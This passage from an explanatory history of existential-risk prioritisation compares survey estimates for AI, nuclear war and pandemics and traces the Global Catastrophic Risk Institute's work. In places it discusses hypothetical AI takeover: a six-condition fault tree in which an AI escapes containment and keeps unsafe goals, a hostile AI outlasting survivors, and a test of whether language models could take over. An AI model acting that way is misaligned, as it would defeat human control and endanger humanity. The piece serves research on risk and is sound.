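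Estimates of how much worse extinction would be than mass death differ enormously. Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion in 2004 and called this very conservative, as Matthew Rendall notes in a paper on population ethics. Divided equally among the 6.4 billion people then alive, that is about $94,000 each. At that rate, a war that killed 99% of them would cost $594 trillion, and killing everyone else would add only $6 trillion. Rendall also quotes an estimate that a war that killed everyone would be something like a million times worse than one that killed 99%. Better evidence about nuclear weapons or AI would not reconcile these estimates, because they reflect different views about the value of future people.

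The gap also depends on how long humanity would otherwise last, so people who think humanity is probably doomed anyway have less reason to prioritize preventing extinction. Shulman told GiveWell that the Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction every year. At that rate civilization would last about 1,000 years on average, a millionth of the time Parfit had in mind. But Shulman thought the annual risk could fall as humanity ran out of dangerous new technologies to discover, as violence declined and as people settled in space, and he expected a civilization descended from ours to exist in a million years.

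Few institutions acted on Parfit's view. Shulman noted that governments sometimes accept costs for the sake of future generations, for example in climate policy, but rarely apply the principle consistently. Some economists, including William Nordhaus, objected that the principle would also require people to save and invest far more than they would tolerate. In 2013 Shulman knew of no major philanthropist who funded work on catastrophic risks mainly for the sake of future generations.

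Parfit's argument gives no reason to rank AI above other threats, since both wars he compares are nuclear. Someone who accepts it still has to know which hazards are likely to kill everyone before ranking them.

### The 2008 survey

The Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks from 17 to 20 July 2008. Its topics ranged from nuclear terrorism and pandemics to supernovae, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Conference* (2008). Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, by a journalist who attended, says Bostrom believed it might be the first conference to cover the whole range of such risks.

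Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the institute, and Bostrom informally surveyed the participants, asking for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. They published the medians in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), but did not report how many people answered or what their specialties were. The last column below, which is not in their report, divides the chance of extinction by the chance of at least a billion deaths.

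| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction ÷ billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
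| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |

The ranking changes with the number of deaths. Leaving aside "all wars", which overlaps with nuclear war, natural pandemics rank first for killing a million people, and AI ranks second to last. For a billion deaths, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and nanotechnology weapons tie for first, and AI ties with natural pandemics. For extinction, AI and nanotechnology weapons tie for first, and natural pandemics rank near the bottom.

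The median estimate of extinction from all causes was 19%. The astronomer Martin Rees had given even odds, but for the survival of civilization, so the two figures are not comparable.

Climate change is missing from the table because Sandberg and Bostrom did not ask about it. Their survey therefore can't be used to compare AI with climate change, the cause that received most of the Skoll fund's grants. When invited to name other risks, several respondents added climate disasters, and several named a totalitarian world government.

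The respondents' advice to policymakers did not simply follow their estimates of extinction risk. Several called for nuclear disarmament, or at least for arsenals too small to cause an existential catastrophe. Respondents also showed much interest in defenses against the misuse of biotechnology, and other suggestions included refuges and preparing for broad categories of disaster. They disagreed about AI and nanotechnology. Some wanted governments to avoid funding these technologies, while others wanted crash programs to make sure that the technologies ended up in the right hands.

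### How far to trust the ratio

The last column gives a rough estimate of the chance that a hazard would kill everyone if it killed a billion people. For nuclear war, this is 1% divided by 10%, or 10%. For AI, it is 5% divided by 5%, or 100%, which would mean that any AI disaster that killed a billion people would also kill everyone else.

A high ratio does not by itself make a hazard a priority. Nanotechnology accidents have a ratio of 50%, but the respondents thought they were one-tenth as likely as AI to cause extinction.

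The ratio is also unreliable, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Suppose three people answer the questions about AI:

| Respondent | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| B | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| C | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |

The median answer to both questions is 5%, so the ratio of the medians is 100%. But only A believes that an AI disaster on this scale would certainly kill everyone, and the median of the three individual ratios is 10%. The real respondents may have agreed with one another more than these three do, but we can't tell from the published medians.

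Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) give a similar warning in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. If researchers combine a group's median probability that superintelligence will arrive with its median probability that superintelligence would then cause extinction, the result can differ substantially from the group's median probability of extinction from superintelligence.

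Sandberg and Bostrom excluded blank answers, but acknowledged that some people may have left a blank to mean zero. If people who thought extinction by AI was impossible skipped that question, the 5% figure is too high.

Sandberg and Bostrom also warned of psychological biases such as unpacking bias, the tendency to judge an event more probable when someone spells out the ways it could happen. Beard and colleagues add that people surveyed at a conference may influence one another. Yudkowsky spoke at the Oxford conference, so some respondents may have just heard him.

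These problems make the exact ratios unreliable. The broad contrast between AI and natural pandemics is more believable, because rounding and a few missing answers would be unlikely to produce a hundredfold difference.

### Whether humanity would recover

One explanation for the contrast comes from Shulman's 2013 conversation with GiveWell. The existential risk from a hazard is the chance that it causes a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that humanity never recovers. Shulman thought the chance of never recovering was low for nuclear war and most other catastrophes, but particularly high for AI.

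He compared what survivors would face after each disaster. A large nuclear war might cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. But the smoke would gradually clear, so people who survived the worst years would face easier conditions later. A hostile AI would become more capable, so people who survived its first attack would face a stronger enemy. This argument depends on the AI being able to keep itself running. If it still needed people to maintain its power stations and computer factories, it might decline along with the civilization it had attacked.

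Whether nuclear war or AI ranks as the larger existential risk depends on how likely civilization is to recover from a nuclear war. In the survey, the estimated chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion people was 10%, and the estimated chance of extinction from AI was 5%. The two existential risks would be equal if half of such wars ended civilization permanently.

That is possible in principle, because survivors might never rebuild. Sandberg and Bostrom asked only about deaths, so their extinction column leaves out permanent collapse. Shulman judged such a collapse improbable, but GiveWell's notes do not include detailed evidence for this. He also pointed out that researchers often skip the question. Estimates of asteroid risk, for example, rarely include the chance that an impact would cause extinction.

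In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, the philosopher Toby Ord supported Shulman's judgment about nuclear war. He said there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction, and no solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilization. But he expected arsenals to grow, perhaps by a lot. His point applies more strongly to extinction than to permanent collapse, because no worldwide industrial civilization has ever collapsed, so nobody has seen whether one can recover.

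Catastrophes can also combine. Beard and colleagues describe a typical global catastrophe as a triggering event, a breakdown that spreads the damage around the world, and a failure to limit that damage. Shulman accepted a version of this for climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, had found it very improbable that warming would kill everyone directly, but Shulman told GiveWell that less severe warming might still interact with other problems and cause civilization to collapse.

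If a nuclear war struck a world already short of food, survivors would have fewer reserves, and Shulman's argument for recovery would be weaker. Other hazards can also increase the danger from AI, since an AI might use nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. Such combinations are a better reason to distrust separate figures for each hazard than to rank any one hazard higher, and Baum declined to rank the risks.

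Shulman himself also objected that people who think a risk is large are more likely to write about it, so published estimates tend to be too high. The same probably applies to people who attend a conference on catastrophes. This selection effect would favor AI in the ranking only if it inflated the AI estimates by a larger factor than the others.

### Comparisons since 2013

A forecasting tournament in 2022 provides some evidence on this point. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Superforecasters have strong records of predicting events over short periods, usually in politics and economics, and most have no professional stake in any particular catastrophe. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity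 within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these median forecasts by superforecasters for 2100:

| Hazard | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

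The superforecasters gave much lower figures than the 2008 respondents, but both groups judged AI about half as likely as nuclear war to cause mass death and about five times as likely to cause extinction. The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, so they are less comparable.

The superforecasters did not think an AI catastrophe would almost always end in extinction. Some participants argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. This is a reasonable objection to a forecast of extinction but a weaker reply to Shulman, because isolated survivors who could never regain control of their future would still have suffered an existential catastrophe.

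AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, eight times the superforecasters' figure. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the corresponding expert figure for nuclear war as 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure. In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI, as the institute stressed, but in proportion they were almost as far apart on nuclear extinction. If selection explains the experts' higher estimates, it seems to have raised both by a similar factor and left the ranking almost unchanged.

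In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. His estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, compared with about five times in the tournament. In 2024 he gave no new figures but said that the nuclear risk had risen, the climate risk had fallen, and developments in AI and pandemics had raised those risks in some ways and lowered them in others.

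Michael Aird questioned the precision of these numbers in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. Ord had said that each could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction, and Aird thought that even the order of magnitude was uncertain. Aird also could not tell whether Ord's figure for "unaligned AI" included people deliberately misusing AI. Including misuse would make AI's top ranking less surprising.

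The tournament also showed that people may not fund risks in the order they rank them. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 additional researchers. When the organizers asked them to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on any of these risks, the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear war first and AI second. They may have thought that nuclear risk deserved more money in total but that AI was more underfunded.

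Later checks have not shown whose risk estimates are better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had performed equally well overall on the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Good short-term forecasts may not imply good forecasts for 2100. Wording can also greatly affect estimates of very small probabilities. Readers of the tournament announcement discussed a survey in which members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages.

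Most of the figures published in 2025 and 2026 cover AI alone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Before a public event at Harvard, attendees' median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and also to changes in wording and more than two years of AI progress.

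In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because the arguments persuade people who study them, or because people who are already worried are more likely to study them.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the researchers' question. The models' median estimate was 10%, and nine-tenths of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The models' agreement is weak evidence because they learned from much of the same human writing.

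None of these results includes a matching estimate for nuclear war or pandemics, so they can't show which risk is largest. They are also hard to compare with the 2008 survey because they combine extinction with the loss of human control. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a mean forecast of 5% from the prediction site Metaculus, as of March 2026, for extinction or near-extinction by 2100, but that figure covers all causes.

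The 2022 tournament therefore remains the most useful comparison between hazards, although its participants stopped updating their forecasts a month before the release of ChatGPT. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a median estimate of 1% for human extinction by 2100, assuming that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would arrive by 2070. Without that assumption, the same people's median estimate for extinction from AI had been 0.225%. The assumption looks much more plausible in December 2026 than it did in 2022, which probably widens AI's lead over nuclear war as a cause of extinction. This change may also have put AI ahead of nuclear war as a cause of mass death, but no comparable survey has tested this.

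## The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute: comparing actions instead of risks

Participants in the Oxford survey of 2008 and the forecasting tournament of 2022 estimated how likely each catastrophe was. Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), has argued since at least 2015 that even good estimates of this kind are not enough to decide what to do next. He wanted to compare the actions people could take to reduce the risks. The next dollar might then go to a small danger with a cheap remedy before a large danger that nobody knew how to reduce.

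Comparing actions does not rule out putting AI first, since research on safe AI might turn out to be the best action. Baum declined to assume this before making the comparison, and he had trouble finding anyone to fund that work.

### Why Baum and Barrett started a new institute

Baum (2015) said in a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum that he and Tony Barrett founded the institute because they had seen none that worked across all the risks with rigorous methods of risk analysis and risk management. Risk analysts estimate how likely a harmful event is and how much damage it would do, then look for the best ways to reduce either. Governments and companies already employed them, Baum said, but generally to study smaller risks.

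Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute also covered many risks, so Baum based his case for a new organization on its methods. He described the Oxford institute as more philosophical than his own. He said Oxford developed fundamental theory and GCRI tried to make the ideas more practical, though he called this a simplification and said the two coordinated informally.

Baum gave this account four years after the founding, and GCRI's first mission statement suggests a looser purpose: to help mobilize "the world's intellectual and professional resources" against humanity's gravest threats. Baum (2015), in *February Newsletter*, recalled that GCRI at first aimed to lead a large community of people working on catastrophic risk and to do its own research. Neither aim required it to compare risks or actions. In its plans for 2019, GCRI wrote that it was meant from the beginning to determine which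 risks and remedies were most important, but that is also a later recollection.

### Three reasons for not ranking risks

When a forum reader asked in March 2015 which risks worried him most, Baum replied that he shied away from ranking them.

One reason was that the risks affect one another. The physicist Max Tegmark had just discussed how AI could change the risk of nuclear war if armed forces used it to command and control their weapons. A war that began with a faulty AI warning system would count as both an AI risk and a nuclear risk, so two analysts who agreed on every fact could still rank the two differently. This makes a ranking somewhat arbitrary but still useful, because an analyst can count the shared scenario under both risks and say so.

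Baum's main objection was that people need to rank their possible actions, because they sometimes have better opportunities to reduce a smaller risk. He suggested that perhaps some astronomers should work on asteroids, even though a major impact is improbable.

The order also depends on the period. For the following 12 months, Baum thought nuclear war and pandemics were probably the biggest risks. Over 50 to 100 years, he would add a mix of environmental and technological risks. He did rank risks here, but only for specific periods. The period matters for AI because someone who expected superintelligence in 2060 could have called it the greatest danger of the century and still put nuclear war first for 2015.

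### When a small risk should come first

Ranking actions can reverse a ranking of risks. In a hypothetical example, a donor can afford only one of two projects that cost the same.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Share of the risk the project removes | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large risk | 5% | one-thousandth | 0.005 |
| Small risk | 0.1% | one-tenth | 0.01 |

The large risk is 50 times as likely as the small one, so a donor who looked only at the first column would choose the project on the large risk, even though the project on the small risk prevents twice as much expected catastrophe.

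The result assumes that the two catastrophes are equally bad. If the larger risk would do more than twice as much lasting harm, the project to reduce it is the better choice. Shulman's argument about recovery concerned this kind of difference in lasting harm.

The size of a risk also limits how much good anyone can do by reducing it. Eliminating the small risk removes only 0.1 percentage points. Cutting the large risk by one-fiftieth removes just as much and leaves 4.9 points to work on. Size therefore matters more to a large funder than to a small one. It is also a sensible guide to where to look for remedies when nobody has found any yet.

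The Singularity Institute's case for AI already included claims about actions, in its premises about neglectedness and tractability. Yudkowsky's disagreement with Baum was partly about the third column of the table. In 2013 nobody had good evidence of how much a year of research would reduce AI risk, so Yudkowsky could not prove that AI research was the best use of money. But Baum's method requires an estimate like this for every action on every risk, and producing those estimates is harder than ranking a dozen hazards.

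### The early research

Baum stated his three reasons in 2015, so they need checking against what he and GCRI published earlier. By 2013 he was already studying how catastrophes interact and saying that they have different timelines. His insistence on ranking actions instead of risks is harder to find in that earlier work.

The clearest early work on how catastrophic risks interact is a March 2013 paper on a "double catastrophe" (Baum, *Publications*). Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra considered a world that had started to cool itself by spreading reflective particles in the stratosphere. These particles fall out within a few years, so people have to keep replacing them. In the scenario, a separate catastrophe such as a nuclear war or a pandemic causes society to collapse, and the replacement stops. The warming that the particles had been holding back then arrives quickly, when survivors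 are least able to cope with it. An analyst who studied geoengineering and pandemics separately could miss this danger. The scenario does not show how likely the combination is, and it requires the world to have adopted geoengineering first.

Baum told GiveWell in October 2013 that an asteroid could strike at any time, but that catastrophic climate change would not happen in the very near future. He thought that nuclear risk was falling as the United States and Russia reduced their arsenals, that environmental risk would probably get worse, and that the risks from emerging technologies were growing on balance. He expected total risk to rise, but with low confidence. His optimism about nuclear weapons now looks mistaken. In his letter in GCRI's *2024 Annual Report*, he cites the war in Ukraine and unresolved tensions between nuclear-armed states.

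The evidence that Baum compared actions instead of risks in 2013 is mixed. The cross-cutting research he recommended in the same interview included deciding which areas to focus resources on, which is close to ranking risks. Nine days later, in a Scientific American review of *Our Final Invention*, a book about AI, he judged a major AI event much more probable than a major asteroid impact and concluded that AI should get a lot more attention. But he also complained that the book spent only about half a chapter on what to do about AI. So he cared about remedies in 2013 but did not yet object to ranking risks.

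#### Nuclear war by mistake

The institute's most detailed early study, by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, produced widely varying estimates of the yearly probability of nuclear war. It covered only inadvertent war, in which the United States or Russia wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches nuclear weapons in response. Baum told GiveWell that many of the study's parameters were poorly known, including how likely people are to respond to a false alarm.

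A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how one unknown can have such a large effect. Suppose a serious false alarm occurs once a year, and the chance that leaders would respond by launching is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The yearly chance of war is then between 0.001% and 1%. Better records of false alarms would barely narrow this range, because the uncertainty is about how leaders would behave.

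Comparing actions only partly solves the problem. Halving the number of false alarms halves the risk whether it is 1% or 0.001%, so someone choosing between two measures against false alarms does not need to know the figure. A donor choosing between reducing false alarms and funding AI research needs to know it, because halving the risk removes 0.5 percentage points if the risk is 1% but only 0.0005 if it is 0.001%. Comparing actions is therefore easiest within one risk, but Baum founded GCRI to work across all of them.

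Another difficulty he mentioned to GiveWell is that publishing an estimate can change the risk itself, since an alarming figure may prompt people to act. Small disasters can have the same effect by drawing attention to a danger.

#### What the institute wrote about AI

Baum had studied AI before he founded GCRI. In 2009 he surveyed researchers in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across many subjects as people do. He published the results in January 2011 with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and with Ted Goertzel, as "How long until human-level AI?" The experts' projections varied widely, and Baum later described their division over what would happen, and when, as a core result. The survey was therefore a reason to be uncertain about the first premise of the AI argument, that superintelligence is possible this century, rather than to confidently accept or reject it.

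None of the seven academic articles from 2013 in GCRI's *Publications* has AI in its title. Besides nuclear war and the double catastrophe, they cover bioengineering, recovery from disasters, an international treaty on emerging technologies, radio transmissions into space, and the teaching of astrobiology. GCRI's first news summary, from spring 2013, covered asteroids, climate change, nuclear weapons and disease, but it also had no item about AI itself.

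These gaps do not amount to a rejection. Grant Wilson's treaty proposal covered all catastrophic risks from emerging technologies. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) lists it among the measures that could help with technological disasters in general, a category that includes AI. A news summary also depends on what happened that season, and in February 2013 a meteor had exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk.

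### Measures against many catastrophes at once

If one precaution helps against several catastrophes, people can adopt it without first agreeing on which catastrophe is most likely. Baum gave GiveWell a list of such cross-cutting measures in 2013. Four of them would mainly help people survive:

- larger grain stores
- bunkers
- more local self-sufficiency
- space colonization

The others would mainly make catastrophes less likely:

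- political transparency
- altruism and humanitarian concern for people in other countries
- goodwill between nations
- energy conservation, which limits both climate change and competition for resources

Baum reported a general consensus that grain stores and bunkers on Earth would be more cost-effective than putting more people in space. He thought this would hold for decades and possibly for hundreds of millions of years, after which humanity would have to leave Earth. By 2015 he was somewhat more favorable to space programs. His colleague Haqq-Misra had persuaded him that governments may pay for them anyway, for political or scientific reasons, so adding protection against catastrophe could be fairly cheap.

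He also argued that governments are more likely to prepare for a global catastrophe if the same preparations help with hurricanes and droughts, which voters have experienced. Later work at the institute included more unusual ideas, such as David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce's proposal to grow food from trees, fossil fuels and other organic material during a nuclear winter.

Food stores would also help after a volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, either of which could block sunlight in the same way. Baum and Barrett observed that such overlaps make it somewhat less important to measure the risks. The relative size of two dangers matters less if the same action works against both.

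The overlap is weakest for AI. Baum and Barrett accepted that a more resilient society would not help if the initial disaster killed everyone, and they gave superintelligence as one of the few disasters that might do so. Anyone who thought AI accounted for most of the extinction risk would therefore see little reason to buy grain. Transparency and goodwill between nations are more promising, because they might discourage governments from racing to build dangerous systems.

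### AI as a serious but speculative risk

Baum suggested to GiveWell that someone should raise AI safety with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA played a very large role in AI research, so persuading it to build safety into its robotics programs could greatly affect the field. He thought this had a reasonable chance of success, because the Defense Department cared about security and was used to running programs that could cause bad accidents. But he warned that AI risk was "speculative" and that the department might prefer more tangible goals.

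In this proposal, Baum applied his approach by looking for an organization that already made important decisions and asking what would appeal to it. He used "speculative" to describe the evidence and saw this as an obstacle to persuading officials. He did not say the risk was too small to bother with.

In Scientific American he was more alarmed. The book under review was by the documentary maker James Barrat, whom Baum knew personally. Baum disclosed that he was also an unpaid research adviser to MIRI. The review can be compared with the six premises of the case for putting AI first:

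- **Possible this century.** A transformative AI might arrive within a few decades, or even ten years. But Baum was "not so sure" that Barrat was right to expect trouble, and thought AI might prove less transformative than Barrat believed.
- **Unsafe by default.** He thought human extinction or some other evil was the more likely result of superintelligence.
- **Irreversible.** People would have no chance of defeating a hostile superintelligence, so they had to get the design right beforehand.
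- **Useful against other risks.** A safe AI could solve many of the world's problems.
- **Neglected.** AI got less attention than asteroids and deserved a lot more.
- **Open to a small group.** Here he leaned the other way. Dangerous AI was easier to build than safe AI and would therefore probably come first, so society also had to stop people from building it.

Baum therefore accepted most of the argument, at least in a popular article, but he had real doubts about the first premise and answered the last differently. He wanted to redirect the economic and military pressures behind AI, which would take many people, whereas Yudkowsky relied on one careful team. Baum suggested that a ban on high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, might be a place to start.

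He conceded that AI could "trump" climate change, because the worst effects of warming would take centuries to arrive and AI might make them irrelevant. But he did not say that AI should come before every other risk. He wrote as an individual, and GCRI's publication list carries a notice that the views are the authors' alone.

### Scattered projects and single-risk funders

A small group that refuses to rank risks may end up doing a little of everything. When a forum reader asked Baum in 2015 about his biggest mistake, he said that GCRI had let itself get caught up in an "ad hoc, unfocused mix of projects" instead of setting better priorities. GCRI's 2013 publications fit that description. They covered nuclear war, bioengineering and messages to extraterrestrials, even though the institute had very few staff. In March 2015 Baum was still its only full-time employee.

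Ranking risks would not necessarily have solved this problem. The Singularity Institute put AI first and still spent years on side projects, but that priority gave it a standard for deciding what to drop in 2013. GCRI did not begin developing such a standard until 2015.

In practice the institute favored work on the risk of nuclear weapons. Baum was proudest of its work with influential people on that topic, including talks at the United Nations and at Washington think tanks. He called biological risks "our big missing piece", even though he had just named pandemics as one of the two biggest risks for the coming year. The institute seems to have chosen its work more by opportunity and expertise than by comparing risks or actions.

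Relying on grants for single risks also tends to lead an institute to study risks separately, whatever its founders intended. Baum said that most institutional funders had programs on only one risk at a time. The US Department of Homeland Security, for example, sponsored a GCRI project on synthetic biology. GCRI was paying for its comparison of risks with part of the funding for other projects, and Baum hoped for up to about $1 million a year, roughly what the Oxford institute and MIRI each spent.

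### The integrated assessment

Baum's answer was the integrated assessment, a single study of all the catastrophic risks to find the best ways to reduce them. He announced it in February 2015 as GCRI's main project and changed the institute's mission statement to match.

*What Are the Best Ways to Prevent Global Catastrophe?* (Baum 2015) described three steps for comparing actions. Researchers first estimate how likely each catastrophe is, when it might happen, how bad it would be and how it might interact with the others. They then estimate how much each possible action would reduce the risk and what it would cost, and consider any moral or legal problems. Finally, they check what other people are already doing, to see where more support would make the most difference. They repeat the steps as they learn more, and ask people in government and industry which actions are realistic.

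Baum gave the field's central dispute as an example. Some people thought the biggest risks came from technologies such as AI and favored research on Friendly AI, while others thought the biggest risk was global warming and favored a carbon tax. He said he did not have an answer, and that it would be "rather poor form" to prejudge the research.

He also suggested that there might be no single answer, because people have different abilities and opportunities. This is good career advice, since an expert on climate policy would probably be of little use in the mathematics of AI. It is less helpful to a philanthropist, whose money can go to either cause. GCRI recognized this in its 2019 plans, which list philanthropic money and policymakers' attention among the resources that somebody has to divide between the risks.

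#### The mathematics of choosing actions

Baum and Barrett presented a fuller version at a conference in Los Angeles in March 2017. They measured the cost-effectiveness of an action roughly as follows:

cost-effectiveness = (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *X* ÷ *C*

*P*₀ is the probability of a global catastrophe without the action, *P*₁ is the probability with it, *X* is the severity of the catastrophe and *C* is the cost of the action. If *X* is the same for every catastrophe, it cancels out of a comparison between two actions, so nobody has to put a value on the whole human future.

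Baum and Barrett acknowledged that *X* is not the same for every catastrophe, but they left that problem for later work, along with the question of what happens if *X* is infinite. This is a serious gap in any comparison that includes AI, because people who argued for putting AI first relied heavily on differences in severity.

A donor with a fixed budget also has to find the best combination of actions. Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem, after a traveler choosing what to pack in a limited space. Even a correct ranking of single actions can lead the donor to the wrong combination. Suppose, with invented figures, that a donor has $10 million. Project A costs $6 million and removes 0.012 percentage points of risk. Projects B and C cost $5 million each and remove 0.009 points each. A removes the most risk per dollar, but funding it leaves too little money for B or C. B and C together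 remove 0.018 points, 50% more than A alone.

#### Whether survivors would recover

Baum and Barrett also disagreed with Parfit about his two wars. They argued that a war that kills 99% of people is much less bad than extinction only if the survivors rebuild. If civilization never recovers, most of the future is lost in both cases. They saw reason to think that survivors often would not recover, whereas Shulman thought recovery was likely after nuclear war and most other catastrophes.

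Much of the ranking depends on how likely recovery is. If it is unlikely, nuclear war and pandemics rank closer to AI as threats to the long-term future, and food stores and local self-sufficiency become more valuable. Baum and Barrett called the aftermath of catastrophes the subject's largest area of uncertainty and said researchers had studied it poorly, so their own claim about recovery is uncertain too.

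#### How they treated superintelligence

For AI, Baum and Barrett used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers draw to show which failures must combine to produce an accident. Their tree concerns an AI that repeatedly improves itself. Catastrophe requires all of these conditions:

1. Superintelligence is physically possible.
2. Someone builds an initial AI that starts to improve itself.
3. Attempts to contain it fail.
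4. People fail to give it safe goals.
5. It does not adopt safe goals on its own.
6. Nothing deters it, whether people, another AI or something else.

The tree's structure helps explain why informed people disagree so much. If each of the six conditions has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the chance of catastrophe is about 1.6%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 53%. These figures are only illustrations, and Baum and Barrett warned that numbers for the tree would often be uncertain. They valued it mainly for making assumptions visible. The tree can also help identify where to act, since preventing any one of the conditions prevents this kind of catastrophe.

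Baum and Barrett then turned to an argument that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had used in favor of AI, that a safe superintelligence could prevent other catastrophes. They treated this as a dilemma for whoever decides whether to launch one. If a safe superintelligence would remove every other risk, launching an AI makes the world safer only when the chance of its going wrong is lower than the combined chance of the catastrophes it would prevent. If nuclear war and pandemics are unlikely, people have time to wait until they understand AI better. Even someone who cares only about AI policy therefore needs estimates for the other risks, which is perhaps the best argument for studying them together.

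Baum and Barrett presented a concept and some initial work but did not use these methods to produce a finished ranking of actions, so their paper could not settle whether Friendly AI research was a better investment than a carbon tax.

### How AI became the largest subject

While the integrated assessment made slow progress, GCRI published more and more about AI. Six of the eight academic articles it lists for 2017 concern AI or robotics, including a survey that found 45 projects in 30 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence. When Baum presented the integrated assessment at the Cambridge centre, he emphasized AI, according to CSER's *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*.

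In 2018 GCRI published six research papers and briefed the US Congress on AI and national security. It had about 1.5 full-time workers and a budget of around $140,000, according to a forum post, *global catastrophic risk institute 2018 2019 updates*. The budget was about one-seventh of what Baum had hoped to raise each year for the integrated assessment alone.

By 2019 AI was GCRI's largest focus. In its plans for that year, the institute gave two reasons. Many funders asked for work on AI, and there were plenty of good opportunities, since few people were studying the social and political side of AI and GCRI could borrow lessons from research on climate change. The opportunities are a reason that fits Baum's principle that people should follow the best ones, but the funders' requests fit it only if the funders had compared the options themselves. GCRI had thus arrived at something like an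 AI-first agenda without ever concluding that AI was the greatest risk or the best investment.

In the plans, GCRI called work across risks the "conceptual heart" of the institute but reported that this work had never received significant funding. It thought funders were making a mistake by showing so little interest in which risks were most important. The funders had some reason to be reluctant, though. A detailed study of one route to nuclear war had left its probability uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and a comparison of every risk might have been no more decisive. GCRI shared some of this doubt. It was reconsidering whether its long interviews with AI experts were worth the time, and it advised people to focus where possible on simpler decisions that did not require numbers.

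### Since 2024

GCRI was largest in 2021 and 2022, when it had five people. In late 2024 Barrett left for the Department of Homeland Security, leaving Baum as the only member of the core team. In the 2024 report Baum wrote that funders and others had been more interested in work on specific risks than in comparisons across them, but he took full responsibility for the institute's small size. He had considered closing it but decided to continue because he still saw a need for an independent group that covers all the risks, partly because work on one danger can make another worse.

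Baum's view of AI is still cautious. In July 2024 he published a seven-part test of whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could take over the world, and found that the models of the time fell short on all seven parts. In April 2025 he remained skeptical, citing the theory that such models are "bags of heuristics", or large collections of rules of thumb. Baum (2026) judges an imminent takeover unlikely but finds the uncertainty worrying. AI has advanced a great deal since the 2024 test, so the test result is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

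Most of his recent work concerns politics. Since April 2025 he has written a series on democracy and catastrophic risk, because the 2024 US election and the second Trump administration alarmed him. He now thinks that experts like him helped weaken democracy by advising officials directly and leaving citizens out. He wants experts to help citizens organize, as Americans did for nuclear arms control in the 1980s.

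GCRI also published a collection of articles on world peace in March 2026 and a report on militaries and catastrophic risk in August. Baum argues that better relations between rival countries could reduce several dangers at once. He made the same argument in 2013, when he included goodwill between nations on his list for GiveWell.

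## The Cambridge centre: three founders with different priorities

The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) grew out of a conversation about AI between Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the philosopher Huw Price, but it then took on a much broader range of dangers. Its third founder, the astronomer Martin Rees, had been warning about engineered viruses for a decade. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, by contrast, set out to cover every risk and gradually moved toward AI.

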